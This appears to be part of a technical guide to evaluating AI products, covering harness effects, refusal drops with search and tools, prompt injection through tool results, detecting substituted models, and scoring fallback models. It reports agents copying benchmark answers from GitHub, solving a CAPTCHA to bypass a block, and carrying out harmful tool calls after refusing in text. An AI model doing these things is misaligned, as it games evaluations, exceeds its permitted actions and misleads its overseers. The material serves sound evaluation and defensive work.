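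Suppose one harness completes 95% of runs validly and gets 60% of those right, while another completes 75% and gets 76% of those right. Both have a $J$ of 57%. Most of the first harness's failures are wrong answers. The second loses a quarter of its runs to problems such as crashes and timeouts, which an engineer may be able to fix without changing the model.

### When the harness makes little difference

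On some benchmarks the harness barely affects accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

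The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the choice of task 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. Kimi's spread between harnesses was ten times as large on Terminal-Bench 4 as on SWE-Bench Pro V2. One likely reason is that Kimi solves nearly everything on SWE-Bench Pro V2, so a better harness can barely improve its results there.

Token use can differ between harnesses even when scores don't. Kimi used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Vats and Golev (2026) found a much larger gap in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, using two other models on 50 terminal tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose, while pass rates differed by at most eight points. Goose and OpenCode report token use differently, which may account for some of the gap.

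The advantage of an elaborate harness sometimes shrinks as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Scores differed by 19.4 points between the best and worst harnesses for the same model, and by 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness. The OpenHands harness beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In the researchers' own tests on a harder set of bugs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest.

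The pattern reversed on bigger, more open-ended tasks. ProgramBench asks an agent to write a whole program from scratch, and only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode, with Qwen3.7-Max gaining 8.8 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a strong model can fix a bug with few tools because the work follows a familiar routine, and that a weak model can't make use of an elaborate harness on a large project.

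They also ran ablations on ProgramBench by adding one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent. The changes are in percentage points.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Sub-agents designed for this type of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compaction of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

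Compaction cut input tokens by more than half, but it probably removed details of the requirements that the agent needed later. General-purpose sub-agents also lowered scores, even though they made the agent use more tools. The components' effects don't simply add up, so a developer needs to test the final combination as well as each part.

A strong model can still depend heavily on its harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. GLM-5.1's scores stayed within one point across four harnesses. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), by contrast, found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order on AI research tasks in three harness settings. Changing the harness mainly affected how consistent a model was from run to run.

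### A common harness or the developer's own

Evaluators disagree about which harness to use because they want to know different things. A developer choosing a model for an existing harness learns more from a test that runs every model in one common harness, while a customer who will use Claude Code needs a test of Claude in Claude Code.

*Opus 5* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports results for office work from the company's own open-source harness, Stirrup, and for programming from Claude Code. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in harnesses made by the models' developers and the other models in mini-swe-agent, so they label each score with the model, its reasoning effort and its harness.

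The choice of harness can change a score by more than a new model does. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful progress.

Running every model in the same harness can still favor some models, as Claude's and GPT's results in OpenHands and PI show. A model also doesn't always score highest in its developer's own harness. Claude got its highest score in Claude Code on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands. GPT didn't get its highest score in Codex on any of the three. An evaluator who can afford it should run every model in at least two common harnesses and in its developer's own, with the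 same tasks, model version, context window and time limit. Reasoning effort is harder to match, because "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning in different harnesses.

Evaluators also need to control what the tools can access. During work on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online. A harness with better web access could therefore score higher without helping the model solve anything.

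### Effects on refusals, bias and harmful answers

A harness can change whether a model takes an action or leaves it to the user. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of these harnesses ended the run there, and the run scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message to continue with the original task, and then sent it again. GPT-6 Astra then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got full marks, although many companies would prefer it to stop and ask the user.

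Access to search can have a similar effect. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (first titled "Safety Devolution in AI Agents"). The table shows how often each model refused requests from SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful tasks. The last column shows the refusal rates when the models were also instructed to consider safety before searching and before answering.

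| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The safety instructions restored most of the lost refusals in three models and none in the other two. Answers also became more stereotyped with search. On a bias test scored from 1 to 5, where higher is better, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 4.28 without search to 3.54 with Wikipedia and 3.37 with the web. Search made factual answers better, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

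In tests with Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and better search results made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or accuracy. However, the agents also received instructions to search, fetch and summarise, and the researchers suggest these may have made safety a lower priority. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the documents from that of the instructions.

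Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's context. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from Bloomberg, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the passages and 9.2% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, giving very few unsafe answers either way.

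In 94.7% of cases, none of the five passages contained a harmful answer, yet these cases accounted for 81.8% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers. Models sometimes used harmless facts in harmful ways. For example, one model used a passage on how police track vehicles by GPS to give advice on escaping pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their training, even though the prompt told them to use only the documents.

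In a newer test, the content of the documents mattered more. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters four versions of each harmful question: without documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents. These are the shares of questions that two of the models answered accurately.

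| Model | No documents | Answer in a document | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave the most harmful answers when a document contained what the user wanted. Documents that were merely on the same topic made Qwen clearly less safe and Phi-4 slightly less safe, but the other three were no more harmful than without documents. These results support the Bloomberg finding for only some models. Random documents made every model safer, so a longer context can't by itself explain the harm. But a reply that the documents don't contain the answer isn't necessarily a refusal, and the same model might comply once a search finds the right page.

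Access to tools can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even before any tool returns a result. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused fewer harmful requests when their context described tools, and fewer still when the prompt told them to act. The effect also appears in larger models. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them. The average increase across models was 5.7 percentage points.

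A model can refuse a request in writing and still carry it out with a tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) examined harmful tool calls by seven open-weight models and found that 33.6% came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared the same requests in chat and with tools, and found that in the worst cases, models made the tool call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A grader who reads only the final text would count some of these runs as safe, so a safety test has to record every tool call and what it did.

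### Why tool results are untrusted input

A tool result may contain text from anyone. A web page, an email or a shared document can include an instruction such as "forward the user's files to this address", and the model reads it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection. In a related attack, data poisoning, someone plants false or harmful documents in a collection that the system searches.

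Training teaches models to give tool results less authority than the user's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail. The harness can enforce limits that hold even when text in a tool result has misled the model. It can require the user's approval before the model sends, buys or deletes anything. It can also keep an agent that reads unknown web pages away from private files, or give it no way to send data out. Using sub-agents doesn't remove the risk, because a sub-agent that has read a malicious page may repeat the page's instructions in its report. If the application saves those instructions to memory, they can affect later conversations too.

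To test for prompt injection, a tester can put a harmless instruction, such as one to call a dummy tool, in a page that the agent needs for its task. The tester then counts how often the model makes the call and, separately, how often the harness blocks it. The tester also needs to run the same tasks with clean pages, because an agent that ignored everything its tools returned would pass the injection test but couldn't do tasks that depend on those tools.

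## Finding out which model answered and whether the system has changed

The tests of memory, conversation history and tools change one thing at a time and depend on the model staying the same. But a product can switch to another model, or run the same one with different settings, without changing the name on the screen. A tester who doesn't notice may blame memory or tools for a difference caused by either change.

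### Why another model may answer

Usage limits are a common reason. These were ChatGPT's rules in late November 2026, according to OpenAI.

| Situation | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| Free and Go plans | GPT-5.6 Luna answers everyday text chats, without a fixed limit. It also answers when the user selects "Think". |
| A paid user reaches a limit on Medium, High or Extra High | ChatGPT may continue with another available model. |
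| A user on the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly GPT-6 Pro limit | ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. |
| $100 Pro plan and Business plan | GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share one allowance, so switching between them gives no extra messages. |

The switch on the $200 plan changes both the model and its reasoning effort. Someone who puts a long set of test questions to GPT-6 Pro could reach the limit partway through and get a score that combines answers from two models. A name in the model menu can also come to refer to a different model. Accounts set to "Latest" move to either GPT-6.2 or GPT-6, depending on which version of the menu they have, while accounts set to GPT-5.6 Sol stay on it. Testing a numbered version is therefore safer.

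Server errors and heavy load can redirect requests too. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may send requests to a less busy variant when the requested model is overloaded.

Even when the right model answers, the provider may have changed how it runs. Many providers quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. They may also change the temperature, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for detecting substitute models, notes that honest providers make such choices too, usually without documenting them.

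Resellers have a stronger motive to substitute a cheaper model, because they keep the difference in price. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one API. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise each model by features of its answers, such as correctness and the number of reasoning steps. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API. Nine gateways offered GPT-5, and the classifier recognised between 89% and 97% of the answers from five of them, 71% from one, and 48%, 35% and 13% from the other three.

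In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial resellers that offer models in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found that 187 research papers had used at least one of 17 such services. They then tested 24 endpoints (each is one model as offered by one provider) from three of the services. Eleven gave answers that best matched a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Some published results may therefore describe a different model from the one the paper names.

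Some of the 11 may be errors, although the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints only 3% of the time in a controlled trial. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5, but a reseller would have little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for. An endpoint could also pass the test and still answer poorly. All three endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers couldn't establish why.

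### Labels, response fields and logs

The best evidence in ordinary use is the provider's own record of which model answered. In the Claude API, the "model" field names the model that wrote the response, which may not be the one the developer requested. When a request falls back from Fable to Opus, a marker in the response normally shows where the switch happened. But later turns in the same conversation can go straight to Opus with no marker, so Bricken and colleagues recommend checking "usage.iterations", which lists every model that worked on a turn. Software that records only the requested model will credit Fable with answers that Opus wrote.

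Other fields give indirect evidence. OpenAI's API format includes a "system_fingerprint", a code that typically changes when the provider replaces the underlying model. Lin and colleagues held the same 25-turn conversation five times through each gateway. GPT-4o showed one fingerprint through OpenAI's own API but four through one of the gateways. That gateway also reported only 4% of the input as cached, compared with 49% through OpenAI. Changing models interrupts caching, so a low figure can indicate switching, or the gateway may just make little use of the cache.

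A dishonest reseller can write anything in these fields, so they are good evidence only if the developer trusts the company that fills them in.

Event logs are weaker evidence, because they show when something changed but often not what changed. A developer can record the time of each request, the requested and reported models, the reasoning effort, the product version, the token counts and the waiting time. If several of these change suddenly, the developer knows which period to investigate. Waiting time alone is unreliable evidence, since server load and network conditions also affect it.

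Providers' release notes and incident pages can explain why a system's behavior changed, though sometimes late. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced on September 12 that the company had identified the causes of recent quality problems in Claude. The first fault had begun on August 5.

### How a two-sample test works

If the fields and logs are missing or can't be trusted, a tester has to work from the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial APIs with answers from a reference copy of the same model. It audited Llama models, whose weights anyone can download.

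The tester puts the same 20 to 25 prompts to the API and the reference copy, with the same settings, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. A program compares the answers in pairs and measures how similar they are by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. If the API runs the reference model faithfully, an API answer should resemble a reference answer as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two reference answers to a prompt, $z$ and $z'$ two API answers, and $k$ the similarity of a pair. The distance between the two sources is

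$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the result of a coin toss. The reference model answers "heads" 60% of the time and the API 50%. Let $k$ be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers agree 52% of the time, two API answers agree 50% of the time, and a reference answer and an API answer agree 50% of the time. The distance is therefore 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. It would be zero if both sources answered "heads" at the same rate.

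Samples from the same model also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the program shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, for less than $1 per audit. Some endpoints differed more from the published weights than a completely different model would have. But the test can't identify the cause of a difference, so a flagged endpoint might be running the right model with faulty software.

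Replacing only some of the answers is much harder to detect. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers comes from another model, the distance is only $\varepsilon^2$ times the distance for a full replacement, so replacing a fifth of the answers produces 4% of the full distance. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a fifth of the answers came from quantized versions of large Llama models, and the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would have flagged an honest provider.

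Cai and colleagues found similar problems with other checks. Text classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a quantized model's answers from the original's. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantized version 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model.

Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model assigned each token it wrote to be. These are more sensitive to a change in the weights, but the tester needs a copy of the weights for comparison. The strongest option that Cai and colleagues examined is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. It reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but only the provider can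 set it up.

### Newer audits

*API-TAIL* tries to distinguish partial substitution from the settings that honest providers choose. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each API answer is under that model. A provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the auditor finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch. Answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable count as suspicious. The auditor flags the endpoint if it produces more suspicious answers than the real model does under any of 16 to 19 permissible configurations.

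The table shows how often an audit of 200 ordinary requests detected an endpoint that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but sent some requests to another model. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
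| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same substitute model, so whether the audit detects a substitute can depend on how the provider runs it. Still, API-TAIL improved on earlier methods. On short answers, Model Equality Testing never caught 10% substitution when calibrated to accept the same range of honest settings. But API-TAIL requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on GPT or Claude.

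Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, developed IRIS, a test that needs only text from the suspect endpoint and a trusted one. It asks both for random numbers or strings, because models have characteristic biases when they make these up. It can also estimate the share of substituted requests. Suppose 2% of the trusted endpoint's answers look unusual, compared with 62% of the substitute's and 20% of the suspect endpoint's. The estimated share is

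$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{0.20 - 0.02}{0.62 - 0.02} = 30\%$$

On commercial APIs, IRIS caught 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover only pairs of models that the researchers had already found easy enough to tell apart. IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, because their quantization and low-level software differed. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the provider questions, but it doesn't prove fraud.

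Users of a finished product often can't control the prompts or sampling settings that these audits need. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead looks for signs of substitution in the reasoning summaries that some products display.

### Asking a model its name

Asking "What model are you?" is the easiest check, but the answer is weak evidence. A model can't inspect its own weights, so it gives a name it learned in training or read in its context, and a system prompt can supply any name. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell three other models that they were Llama, the models became much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

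Without a misleading prompt, the models usually gave only their family name and developer, which can't distinguish a large model from a small one in the same family. When asked directly about their size or quantization, they were right less than 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues left questions about identity out of their audit because a gateway can easily fake the answers. A wrong name doesn't prove substitution either, since a model may repeat another model's name from earlier in the conversation.

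### Three cases in which the product changed

In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a context window of a million tokens. It began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

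Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The other sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed these faults because the results were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault may not change the final score. It adds that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

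An outsider could have spotted the stray characters at once. The misrouting was less obvious. The model's name would probably have looked right, because the customer had asked for Sonnet 4 and the servers were set up to run it. Repeating a request that had received a bad answer, either in a new conversation or through Bedrock, could have shown that the answer depended on where the request went.

The three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 were easier to isolate because they didn't affect the API. A developer who ran the same tasks every week in Claude Code and directly through the API could have seen that only the Claude Code results got worse. Claude Code also displayed a message about the first change, the lower default effort. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and probably used up customers' allowances faster because it interfered with caching.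 But it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who always started a new session would have missed it.

Anthropic initially struggled to reproduce the bug because two unrelated internal experiments interfered. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on April 14. By then, Anthropic had already reversed the first two changes. It introduced the third on April 16 and published its explanation on April 23.

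In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The company blamed an update to software that handled requests before they reached the model. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that it was made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and brought back outdated instructions that changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok drew on existing posts as a result, even when they contained extremist views.

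People on X could see that Grok's behaviour had changed but not why. During those 16 hours, an outsider could have put the same questions to Grok's public account and to Grok in a private chat. A clear difference between the answers would have suggested that the cause was in the software around the public account. The explanation comes from xAI itself, but the company also said it would publish Grok's new system prompt, which would make later changes to the prompt easier to check.

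### How often to repeat the tests

Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, and then a fault sends 5% of requests to a model that scores 30 points lower. The average falls to

$$0.95 \times 80\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 78.5\%$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall at the 5% significance level, a tester needs $n$ questions before the change and another $n$ after it, where

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

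With $p_1 = 0.80$ and $p_2 = 0.785$, $n$ is about 11,500. Halving the share of redirected requests roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. The table gives $n$ for other shares, with a suggested schedule for a team that can run a few thousand questions a month.

| Requests redirected | New average | Questions in each sample | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 36 | Every day |
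| 20% | 74% | 770 | Every week |
| 10% | 77% | 2,900 | Every month |
| 5% | 78.5% | 11,500 | Before and after a major change |
| 0.8% | 79.8% | 440,000 | Rarely practical |

The last row uses the share of requests that Anthropic's first fault affected in early August 2025. Even if all of those requests had scored 30 points lower, an ordinary accuracy test would have had little chance of detecting the fault.

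Asking the same questions each time reduces the number needed, because the samples no longer differ in difficulty. If 12% of answers switch between right and wrong from one test to the next, about 4,200 questions are enough to detect the fall to 78.5%. The tester should add some new questions each time in case the old ones end up in a model's training data.

A test run at the same time every night could have missed the single hour when Anthropic's misrouting was at its worst. A daily test at a random time would have had a two in three chance of falling within Grok's 16-hour incident, but it would also have needed questions that could provoke extremist answers. Each question should go in a new conversation, since 100 questions in one conversation might all reach the same server. Some tests should also resume old sessions to catch faults like the one in Claude Code.

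Frequent testing produces false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level would produce an average of 2.6 a year even if the system never changed. The tester can set aside a second baseline sample and repeat any test that raises an alarm. If the two tests are independent and both must be significant, false alarms fall to about one every eight years. The chance of catching a real fault also falls, from 80% to 64%, unless the second test is larger.

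Testers should run an extra test as soon as a new product version comes out, the provider's incident page has a new entry or the response fields change. They can also save a set of answers while the system is working well and later compare new answers with them in a two-sample test, as Gao and colleagues suggest for tracking an API over time. This test can detect a change that leaves accuracy almost the same, but a harmless update can trigger it too, so testers still need the scored questions to find out whether the answers have got worse.

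## Scoring a product that answers with more than one model

A tester who knows which model wrote each answer still has to decide how to score a test when two models answered its questions. Independent testers had to make this choice in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, because many benchmarks contain questions on subjects that its classifiers divert to Claude Opus 4.8. They counted the flagged tasks differently, and on some benchmarks that choice changed Fable's score by more than ten points.

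### Four ways to count a flagged task

| Scoring rule | Question it answers | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback model's answers | How well does the product do with the fallback on? | Users of the Claude apps, and developers who turn the fallback on |
| Count every flagged task as a failure | How much of this work will Fable finish by itself? | Developers who call Fable without a fallback |
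| Leave flagged tasks out | How good is Fable at the tasks it is allowed to finish? | People whose work rarely triggers the classifiers |
| Test Claude Mythos, which has the same weights and looser safeguards | What can the core model do? | Safety researchers, and organisations with access to Mythos |

A single run with the fallback on can give every score except the one for Mythos, provided the tester records which tasks switched models.

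Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable dropped from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI's overall index only fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, so it did not reveal that Fable had refused a large share of the science questions.

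The two GPQA scores also show roughly what share of the questions Opus answered. It answered at least 37.6%, because its correct answers make up the difference between the scores, and at most 44.4%, because Fable answered the other 55.56% correctly by itself. Fable's accuracy on the questions it finished was therefore between 89% and 100%. Its low score reflects refusals and is almost useless as a measure of how much science the model knows.

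Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate more of the scores. Vals AI ran the September model with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks and published the number of tasks that involved a fallback. The last two rows of this table are calculated from its figures.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fallback | 23 of 267 | 195 of 262 |
| Score counting the fallback's answers | 85.0% | 22.9% |
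| Score counting those tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score on tasks Fable finished alone | 86.5% (211 of 244) | 41.8% (28 of 67) |
| Score on tasks with a fallback | 69.6% (16 of 23) | 16.4% (32 of 195) |

Fable 5.1 can be reported as solving 11%, 23% or 42% of the tasks in SRE Bench, depending on how fallbacks to another model are scored. The choice matters much less on legal research, where counting fallbacks as failures lowered the score from 55.29% to 54.33%.

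Excluding flagged tasks can also leave too few to score. LatchBio, which tests models on biology, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks the day the model was released. On one of them, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. If it had got five of the seven right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 36% to 92%. LatchBio didn't compare Fable with Opus 5 numerically, partly because the tasks Fable attempted differed in difficulty from the rest.

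Some testers published no score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions.

### Why the two halves of a blended score can't be compared

Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the classifiers divert. Let $A$ be the accuracy on the tasks that the named model finishes alone, and $B$ the accuracy on the diverted ones. The blended score is

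$$P = (1-f)\,A + f\,B$$

Counting diverted tasks as failures removes the second term and leaves $(1-f)A$. Leaving them out gives $A$.

On SRE Bench, Fable's score $A$ is 25 points higher than Opus's score $B$. This doesn't show that Fable is 25 points better, because the classifiers determined which tasks each model got and the two models worked on different ones.

Suppose a benchmark has 80 ordinary tasks and 20 security tasks, and the classifiers divert all the security tasks from Fable to Opus. Fable would solve 90% of the ordinary tasks and 50% of the security tasks, while Opus would solve 80% and 50%. Then $A$ = 90% and $B$ = 50%, a gap of 40 points, even though switching models didn't lower the score. The blended score is 82%, the same as Fable would have scored without the classifiers. Counting fallbacks as failures lowers the score to 72% and leaving them out raises it to 90%, so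 neither figure is accurate for the product or for Fable alone.

To separate the two causes, let $A_d$ be the accuracy that Fable would have had on the diverted tasks. Then

$$A - B = (A - A_d) + (A_d - B)$$

The first bracket is the difference between the tasks, and the second is the difference between the models. A test of Fable can't measure $A_d$, because Fable never gets to finish those tasks.

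Anthropic can measure it by running Mythos on the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 hard tasks in science and engineering, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The tasks that Fable finishes alone should have the same success rate in both tests, apart from chance, so the gap of 5.1 points is an estimate of $f(A_d - B)$, the accuracy that users lose because of the safeguards. If the safeguards intervened in 10% of the runs, the success rate in those runs fell by about 51 points.

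In a footnote quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Paddo points out that the benchmark's listed subjects, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, don't include cybersecurity. He or she also considers the gap clearly real because each score has a standard error of only about two points. But the standard error of the difference is larger, about 2.5 points if the errors are independent, so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points.

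Blending also moves a model's score closer to its fallback's. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, about 3.5 points more than Opus 4.8, with fallbacks on about 8% of tasks. If Opus would have done equally well on those tasks by itself, Fable 5's whole lead came from the other 92%, where it led by an average of about 3.8 points. This correction is small, but it grows with the share of fallbacks.

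On ProgramBench, which asks agents to write whole programs, the fallback share was 100%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the benchmark still ranked Fable 5 at the top. With $f = 1$, the blended score is just $B$, the score of Opus 4.8. Counting fallbacks as failures would give zero, and Fable has no score of its own. Whether or not BestHub is right about the ranking, any score listed for Fable under these conditions measures Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz reports ProgramBench scores of 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8, so the core model was probably somewhat better than Fable's listed score would suggest.

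### Checking the formula on Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam is a set of long tasks from 55 industries. Its evaluators reported Fable 5's results separately for tasks it finished alone, where it passed 22.8%, and tasks that switched to Opus 4.8, where the pass rate was 17.6%. The overall pass rate was 22.0%. Solving the blended-score formula for the share of diverted tasks gives

$$f = \frac{A-P}{A-B} = \frac{22.8-22.0}{22.8-17.6} \approx 15\%$$

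However, the evaluators also reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. With 35% diverted, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because it only allows an implied share of about 13% to 17%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these figures without reconciling them, and the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. They may describe different sets of tasks. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, the benchmark has a full leaderboard and another that drops tasks requiring commercial software, paid services or licensed data. If the 35% came from one set and the pass rates from the other, they wouldn't have to agree. The evaluators may also have weighted some tasks more than others, or counted a refusal in 35% of tasks but classed fewer of them as diverted. Publishing the number of tasks in each group would have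 explained the discrepancy.

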